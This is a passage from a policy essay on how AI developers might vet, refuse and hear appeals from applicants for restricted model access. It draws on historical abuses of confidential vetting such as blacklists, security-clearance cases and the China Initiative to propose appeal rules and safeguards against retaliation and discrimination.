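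Comparing decisions across institutions and countries takes fewer resources. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic's programme had approved them instantly, while OpenAI's kept rejecting them despite having approved a colleague from the same team. One anecdote is weak evidence, and the researcher suspected a bug. But if developers regularly disagreed about the same people, either their standards would differ or one of them would be making mistakes.

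When institutions disagree about an applicant, one that granted access can also report what the applicant did with it. If another company admitted the virologist and saw nothing wrong in a year of work, that is far better evidence than a second opinion on the file. If an American developer refused a scientist, a laboratory abroad could describe how that scientist has handled dangerous pathogens. Developers have a forum for exchanging warnings, but an applicant who wants a developer to hear about good conduct may have to ask for a letter. Agreement between institutions is weak evidence that a decision was right if they all relied on the same report.

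### An appeal procedure

A developer could use these checks to measure how its vetting performs overall, but they would do little for any particular applicant, who needs an appeal. The procedure below would address the failures described above without requiring a court.

| Rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer | Someone outside the vetting team decides the case again and doesn't have to defer to the first adjudicator |
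| Full report | The reviewer reads everything the developer holds, including whatever it withheld from the applicant |
| Questions to the originator | The reviewer can ask whoever made the report what they saw, what they inferred and whether anything has changed |
| Deadlines | The originator answers within 10 days and the reviewer decides within 30, with one extension of 30 days if the applicant or originator needs it |
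| Interim access | The applicant keeps any access that the disputed report doesn't affect; people who already had more may keep it under supervision |
| Correction | The developer sends the result to everyone who received the report and asks each of them to confirm that they have updated their records |

The reviewer should judge whether the applicant ought to get access on the evidence now available. If the reviewer asked only whether the first decision was reasonable, an applicant with a good new answer would still be refused. When a refusal depends on a confidential report, the developer should say in the refusal letter that the applicant can appeal, even if it can't give its reasons.

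The originator may refuse to answer the reviewer's questions. An originator at another company has no duty to help, and a government official may say that the answer is classified. The reviewer shouldn't treat a refusal as proof that the report is false, since the originator may have a good reason to refuse. But the report deserves less weight than one whose originator has answered questions, and a developer can tell originators this when it first agrees to receive their confidential reports. For classified evidence, the developer could use a reviewer with a security clearance or have the official put the questions to someone who can see the file.

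Alsup thought the government should not be able to rely on anything it had refused to give Ibrahim. A developer that adopted this rule could never refuse an applicant because of evidence it had to keep secret, however strong that evidence was. The reviewer's power to question the originator is meant to replace some of what the applicant loses.

When deciding whether to allow access during an appeal, a developer should apply the same threshold for harm as in the original decision. Anthropic already gives Red Team applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest of their request, and it could do the same during an appeal. An established penetration testing firm suspended in the middle of a client's project has a stronger claim to supervised access than a newcomer, because it loses more by waiting. Neither should get it if the confidential report describes an attack in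 progress.

The cost of reviewing appeals by hand is a serious objection for 11.4 million bans, but much less so for an access programme. Even if all 53 people with a card report appealed, that would be about one case a week. Attackers might also use appeals to learn how they were caught. To reduce that risk, the reviewer can follow the same limits on disclosure as the first adjudicator, and the developer can restrict each applicant to one appeal per decision unless a new fact emerges.

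Records of corrections may be the most important to keep. An FBI official once tried to put the subject of a closed investigation back on the watchlist, against the bureau's own policy. Developers should therefore keep a record of a successful appeal next to the original report, because if they delete the report, the next copy to arrive will look like new information.

### The virologist's appeal

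Suppose the virologist received the letter about the closed account, skimmed its list of devices and cards, and answered no to both questions. A thief had used the card number for two small payments, which the virologist never noticed. With the earlier invented numbers, the chance that the virologist is dangerous is 15% after this answer. The developer thinks admitting a dangerous virologist would be 100 times as bad as refusing an honest one, so it refuses access. The virologist appeals three days later.

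At 15%, even supervised access would do more expected harm than refusal, so the virologist gets no interim access to the biology model. The deadline matters because the virologist has only the ordinary model in the meantime.

The reviewer reads the other company's full report. The report includes a match with a payment card but not the dates or amounts of the payments, or where the user signed in, so the reviewer asks for all three. Nine days later the other company replies that someone made two payments of $20 in March, and that the user had always signed in from a country that doesn't appear in the virologist's application. The company still doesn't want the virologist to know about the card.

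The reviewer now has to get information from the bank without revealing why. They ask the virologist to sign a standard form allowing the bank, the phone company and the university's IT office to answer questions. The virologist may well guess that one of the three is relevant to the case, but can't tell which. The bank finds the two payments. On the afternoon of the first, the virologist's physical card was used to buy lunch at the university canteen, and over the following week someone used the card number at six shops abroad. The bank confirms that a thief had the number.

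A thief could have stolen an honest virologist's card number as easily as a dangerous one's, so the match is no longer evidence against the virologist, and its likelihood ratio falls from 60 to about 1. The chance that the virologist is dangerous returns to 0.1%, where it was before the report arrived, and at that level full access is the best choice even for this developer. If the bank had found nothing unusual and the laboratory couldn't explain the payments either, the chance would have risen to about 35%, and the refusal would have stood.

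On day 24 the reviewer admits the virologist and records that the decision changed because of new evidence, not because the first adjudicator made a mistake. The other company amends its report and lists everyone who received it: two more developers and a government office. One of the developers had refused the virologist in July and now reopens the case. The second had copied the warning into its own files without noting where it came from, and corrects the copy. The government office doesn't reply, and the reviewer notes this. The reviewer also gives the virologist a signed letter to show to anyone who brings the matter up again. It states that the developer investigated the account and found no evidence that the virologist had used it.

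## Preventing blacklists, retaliation and discrimination

The reviewer could clear the virologist because the bank and the other developer answered truthfully. But a competitor may deliberately lie about an applicant, or an official may use a security rule to punish a critic, and secrecy makes such abuse hard to tell from an honest mistake. Employers, banks and governments have all misused confidential vetting, sometimes for many years before an outsider found out.

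### Two private lists

The Consulting Association, a small firm in the English Midlands, kept index cards on construction workers. According to SHP's *Secret database held personal information on construction workers*, construction companies paid £3,000 a year to subscribe and £2.20 for each person they looked up, and they could add workers they found "troublesome". The same companies supplied the reports and acted on them. Many of the workers belonged to unions or had complained about safety. ICO's *Construction employment deny list* quotes two entries, "ex-shop steward, definite problem" and "Irish ex-army, bad egg".

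The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, raided the firm in February 2009, after a former construction manager described the blacklist to a newspaper. It found files on 3,213 people. More than 40 companies had used them, and the information was up to 30 years old, according to The Register's *ICO raids and shuts builder blacklist firm* (2009).

The workers could not dispute their entries because nobody had told them the entries existed. Most still didn't know in November 2013, when the ICO wrote to 1,200 of them. The Construction Index's *Information Commissioner reaches out to blacklist victims* (2013) reported that they might be due up to £100,000 each. Hankinson reported that the firm's owner, Ian Kerr, was fined £5,000, which is less than he charged two companies for a year. In 2016 the construction companies agreed to a settlement worth millions.

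Better fact-checking would not have helped many of these people. A man listed as a former shop steward (a union representative) probably had been one. The companies had no rule against using facts irrelevant to whether someone could lay bricks safely.

An out-of-date accusation in World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, harmed Finsbury Park Mosque in London. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, and several other banks refused to take it on. Its managers learned why only in 2015, when the BBC told them that World-Check had linked the mosque to terrorism, according to iMediaEthics' *Thomson Reuters Pays £10K after Linking Mosque to Terrorism*. An extremist preacher had once made the mosque notorious, but its managers had run it lawfully since 2005.

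In February 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned the World-Check database, admitted in court that the database's "Terrorism" label for a London mosque was wrong. It paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017). Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* reported that World-Check's compilers had relied largely on open sources, including Wikipedia. They had given the same label to Maajid Nawaz, who chaired an anti-extremism campaign group. After the settlement, another 25 to 30 people who believed they were on the database contacted the mosque's lawyers (IBTimes UK (2017)), though some may have been mistaken about this.

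An expiry date might have caught the mistake, since the label had been wrong for about nine years when HSBC closed the account. A duty to tell the people listed might also have caught it. Inforrm (2016), a blog on media law, pointed out that charities and campaign groups have no data protection rights and no obvious way to find out that they are listed.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Borden had no new evidence, only his interpretation of old files. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month. Most of its charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives, but one concerned his opposition to a crash programme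 to build the hydrogen bomb, on which the government had asked for his advice.

Before the hearing in spring 1954, the panel spent days reading FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI was tapping his phone and sent reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and a personal enemy. The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. Strauss and three of the other four commissioners then upheld the refusal, a day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to run out.

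Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and a fair panel might have refused him a security clearance for that. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) never gave him a fair hearing. He needed to see the same evidence as the panel and to have his case decided by people with no grudge against him. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

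### A ground that had nothing to do with the job

Executive Order 10450, which President Eisenhower signed in April 1953, affected thousands of people, few of whom had Oppenheimer's fame or good lawyers. It listed "sexual perversion" among the things that could make someone a security risk, and officials used it to remove gay men and lesbians from government jobs, arguing that foreign spies could blackmail them. But the rule itself created much of that danger, since the threat of exposure was so powerful largely because exposure would cost the employee the job.

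Some of the names came from police arrest records. Officials also encouraged ordinary people to report others for "homosexual behavior", according to the ACLU of D.C., a civil liberties group. A neighbour, or a colleague who wanted a promotion, could therefore put any employee at risk by reporting them.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who lost their jobs. The National Archives calls it an "untold number", and Mental Floss, a popular magazine, gives an estimate of 10,000. An encyclopedia entry, *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, puts the total at about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956, but that includes every kind of loyalty and security case. The government benefited from the uncertainty. When journalists asked Eisenhower what share of the dismissals concerned security and what share morality, he was reluctant to answer. The National Park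 Service writes that Americans were led to believe the government was successfully removing communists. Publishing the number of dismissals on each ground every year would have corrected that impression.

Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service fired in 1957, appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear his case. But in 1969 a federal appeals court ruled for Clifford Norton, a NASA budget analyst, because the government had not shown how his private life affected his work. The civil service dropped its general ban on employing gay people in 1975, and President Clinton ended the policy for security clearances in 1995. If officials had needed to show a connection with the job from the start, they could have justified very few of these dismissals.

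### Clearances revoked in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump told every agency to revoke the clearances of 15 people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In August the administration revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials (Cappelletti 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). Trump also issued orders against four law firms, threatening their lawyers' clearances, their access to government buildings and their clients' government contracts. According to the Miami Herald, nine other firms settled to avoid similar orders, so the threat influenced firms that never lost a clearance.

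The President named the people without needing an informant, and the agencies revoked Zaid's clearance without assessing him. Zaid's lawyers stress in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid* (Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues, 2026) that the usual rules require adjudicators to judge each case individually. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Amir Ali found that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government. The Director of National Intelligence had announced the revocation on social media before the President issued his memorandum, and later agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun". Ali blocked the memorandum as it applied to Zaid. Four other judges in the same court had already struck down the orders against the law firms.

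The government appealed. In May 2026 its lawyer told the appeals court that judges could not review a revocation even if the President had acted because of someone's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). Zaid's case was still open in July. That month a private watchdog group asked the acting intelligence director to review and revoke the clearances of people who had worked for Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump (Deese, 2026, *ODNI urged to revoke security clearances for ex-Jack Smith team*).

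Even a final victory for Zaid might protect people only against officials who retaliate without assessing them first. Ali could act because nobody had assessed Zaid. In 2024 the appeals court held that judges can't review the substance of an individual clearance decision, even when the person claims that it violated the Constitution. Suppose an official who disliked Zaid had asked a security office to open a file on him, and the office had found an unpaid debt and written a proper refusal. The courts might then have been unable to intervene. Anyone checking for retaliation has to ask why the file was opened as well as whether its contents support the decision.

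### Scientists with ties to China

The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight the theft of trade secrets. The department never published a full list of cases, but MIT Technology Review counted 77 by the end of 2021, with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, though some cases were still open. In many of the cases against academics, prosecutors alleged that the defendant had hidden a Chinese grant or job, but not that they had stolen anything.

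Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to go on trial. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had given the university false information linking Hu to the Chinese military. The university dismissed Hu after his arrest. A judge acquitted him in September 2021, and the university later offered him his job back.

From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, wrote privately to universities about scientists who seemed to have undisclosed foreign ties, acting on leads from its own staff, the FBI and others. Jeffrey Mervis reported in the journal Science in March 2023 that the letters concerned 246 scientists, of whom 103 lost their jobs. About 81% of the 246 were Asian, and 91% of the ties in question were with China. The universities made the final decisions, but they depended on NIH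 grants and so had good reason to satisfy the agency.

Defenders of both efforts can point to real misconduct. Mervis reports only 14 cases out of 246 in which universities found no evidence for NIH's suspicions. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme and failing to report his income from it to the tax authorities. A funder needs to know whether a scientist has promised the same working hours to two employers. Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official who ended the China Initiative in February 2022, said he had seen no sign of prejudice in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful impression of bias.

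This is good evidence that the ties were real. It doesn't show that the scientists were dangerous, since someone can fail to declare a visiting professorship without giving anything away. It also doesn't show that the search was fair. Nobody looked as hard for undeclared jobs in Germany or Israel, so we can't tell from the figures whether scientists with Chinese ties broke the rules more often or only got caught more often. A comparison group would have helped. Many of the scientists would also have benefited from a chance to correct the form before being punished, as clearance applicants can under SEAD 4.

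### Controls for an access programme

AI developers could repeat all of these abuses, and they have less outside supervision than the NIH. Six controls would make the abuses harder to commit, though each has drawbacks.

| Control | Abuse it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and dated reports, with the name hidden from the applicant if necessary | Anonymous lies from a rival | Some frightened witnesses say nothing |
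| Penalties for knowingly false reports | Malicious tips | Investigations take staff time, and honest people may fear punishment for a mistake |
| Expiry dates | Old accusations that follow someone for decades | A patient attacker can wait |
| A published ban on irrelevant grounds | Refusals for criticism, union work or ancestry | An attacker may pose as a critic, and staff will argue over borderline cases |
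| An outside auditor who can read every file | Retaliation that looks proper on paper | Fees, and one more place from which secrets can leak |
| Published refusal statistics | Bias or a steady rise in refusals that nobody notices | Small numbers can identify people or reveal an investigation |

An auditor should read files on the developer's premises and take away only notes that identify nobody, because copies can leak. Hankinson reported that copies of the Consulting Association's files began to circulate after the ICO had seized them, and that one worker received his own file anonymously in the post. It isn't clear who leaked them.

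### A rival's false tip

A testing firm could win a contract by falsely telling a developer that a rival firm works for criminals. Requiring informants to give their names would discourage this, but would also deter some true reports. Suppose a developer gets 40 anonymous tips a year, 10 of them true. Requiring names might stop 20 of the false tips and 3 of the true ones, which would raise the share of true tips from 25% to 41%.

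If one of those three concerned a biological weapon, the improvement would not be worth it. A developer can avoid the choice by using anonymous tips to start investigations but not to decide applications. For example, if an unsigned tip claims that a client never authorised a test, the adjudicator can call the client and rely on the client's answer.

Penalties should apply only to people who knew that a report was false. American courts have drawn a similar line for security clearances. They generally won't review a trained adjudicator's judgement, but Ali's opinion describes a 2012 ruling that let an employee sue for discrimination on the claim that a colleague had knowingly supplied the false information that prompted a clearance review. A developer can't fine anyone, but it can suspend a customer who lies to it and tell the victim who lied, so that the victim can sue. It should warn people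 of these consequences before they submit a report.

The sender may also be another developer, since the largest companies have agreed to share warnings. If a company deliberately sends a false warning, the others should recheck everything else it sent and not take its next warning on trust.

### Critics and safety testers

Independent researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them, so their logs look like an attacker's. Their findings can also embarrass the developer. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment can therefore cite the logs as a plausible reason to refuse them access, and it may not recognize its own motive.

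In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI companies' terms of use discouraged safety research because researchers feared losing their accounts. They proposed that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith and let independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies.

A ban on considering irrelevant grounds should state that critical articles, testimony to a legislature, lawsuits and published safety flaws cannot count against an applicant. A critic's conduct can still be relevant to access, for example if they publish a working attack before the developer has had time to fix the flaw. The adjudicator should record that conduct but not the critic's opinion of the developer. Staff who handle publicity and litigation should have no say in the decision.

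Statistics alone will rarely prove retaliation, because too few applicants will have criticised the developer. For example, a developer might refuse 15% of all applicants to a tier, but 4 of the 10 who have criticised it in public. Even if criticism made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of at least four refusals among those ten. That result would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove retaliation.

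The auditor would have to read the ten files and compare them with those of similar applicants who had kept quiet. The first page of each file may be the most useful, as Zaid's case suggests. If a file begins with an automatic alert, the developer probably had a genuine concern. If it begins with an executive's email on the day a critical article came out, the auditor should ask whether anyone would have looked into the applicant without the article.

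### Nationality as a shortcut

Developers may be tempted to screen applicants by nationality because checking a passport takes a minute, while checking who funds an applicant's work takes days. The US government imposed nationality screening on Anthropic for a few weeks in June 2026. A developer that adopts it voluntarily should examine what it achieves.

Suppose that 500 of the developer's 5,000 applicants come from one country, and that they include 2 of the 5 dangerous applicants. Applicants from that country would then be six times as likely to be dangerous as the others, but the chance for any one of them would still be only 0.4%. Refusing them all would turn away 498 honest people and stop two dangerous ones, while letting in the other three.

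The earlier formula would not support that. But if admitting a dangerous applicant is 100 times as bad as refusing an honest one, it would support supervising all 500, because their 0.4% falls within the range where supervision does the least harm. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't rule out treating people differently by nationality, and a developer that rejects the idea needs other reasons.

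Screening applicants by nationality has several problems. The figure of two dangerous applicants would in practice come from past investigations, and a developer that mostly investigates people from one country will mostly find offenders from that country, as may have happened with the China Initiative. A state that wants access can recruit someone with a different passport. Discrimination law may also forbid the practice. Better evidence than nationality is usually available. In the chikungunya case, for example, Anthropic followed up a link to a military institute, which would have been worth investigating in any country.

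A developer can ask every applicant who pays for the work, who controls the laboratory and whether anyone could force them to hand over the results. This takes more staff time. It will also miss some people, such as a scientist who answers honestly but whose government later threatens their parents. Where a sanctions or export law requires a nationality check, the developer should do it, cite the law in any refusal, and stop checking when the law no longer requires it.

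Publishing refusal rates by nationality would help outsiders check whether the policy works as described. A higher rate for one country wouldn't prove bias, because its applicants might have weaker documents, but the developer would have to explain the difference. For countries with few applicants, the developer can publish combined figures for a region or for several years.

### When every developer copies one refusal

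Finsbury Park Mosque could not simply change banks, because the other banks used the same database. An applicant faces the same risk if AI companies copy each other's decisions.

Suppose five developers offer similar models. Each wrongly refuses one honest applicant in ten, and wrongly admits four dangerous applicants in ten.

| How the developers decide | Chance that an honest applicant is refused everywhere | Chance that a dangerous applicant gets in somewhere |
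|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 1 in 100,000 | 92% |
| All copy the first developer | 1 in 10 | 40% |

Copying other developers' decisions greatly reduces the chance that a dangerous person gets access, which is a serious reason to do it, but it also excludes a tenth of honest applicants from the whole industry. Real decisions would fall somewhere between the two rows, because developers that receive the same bad report will often make the same mistake without copying each other.

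Developers can get some of the benefits of both sharing information and deciding independently if they share evidence and leave out the verdict. Other developers may copy a verdict such as "refused, high risk", but if they are told the conduct, the date and the reason for doubt, each can make a better decision than it could alone. The drawback is that up to five adjudicators investigate the same applicant, who may have to answer the same questions five times.

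When a warning describes an imminent attack, its recipients may not have time to investigate first. They could immediately suspend the applicant on the sender's word for up to 14 days while they reach their own decision. If they have found no evidence of their own by then and the sender won't answer questions, the suspension should end. This process could shut out an honest applicant for two weeks, and it might let a dangerous one back in if the sender stays silent.
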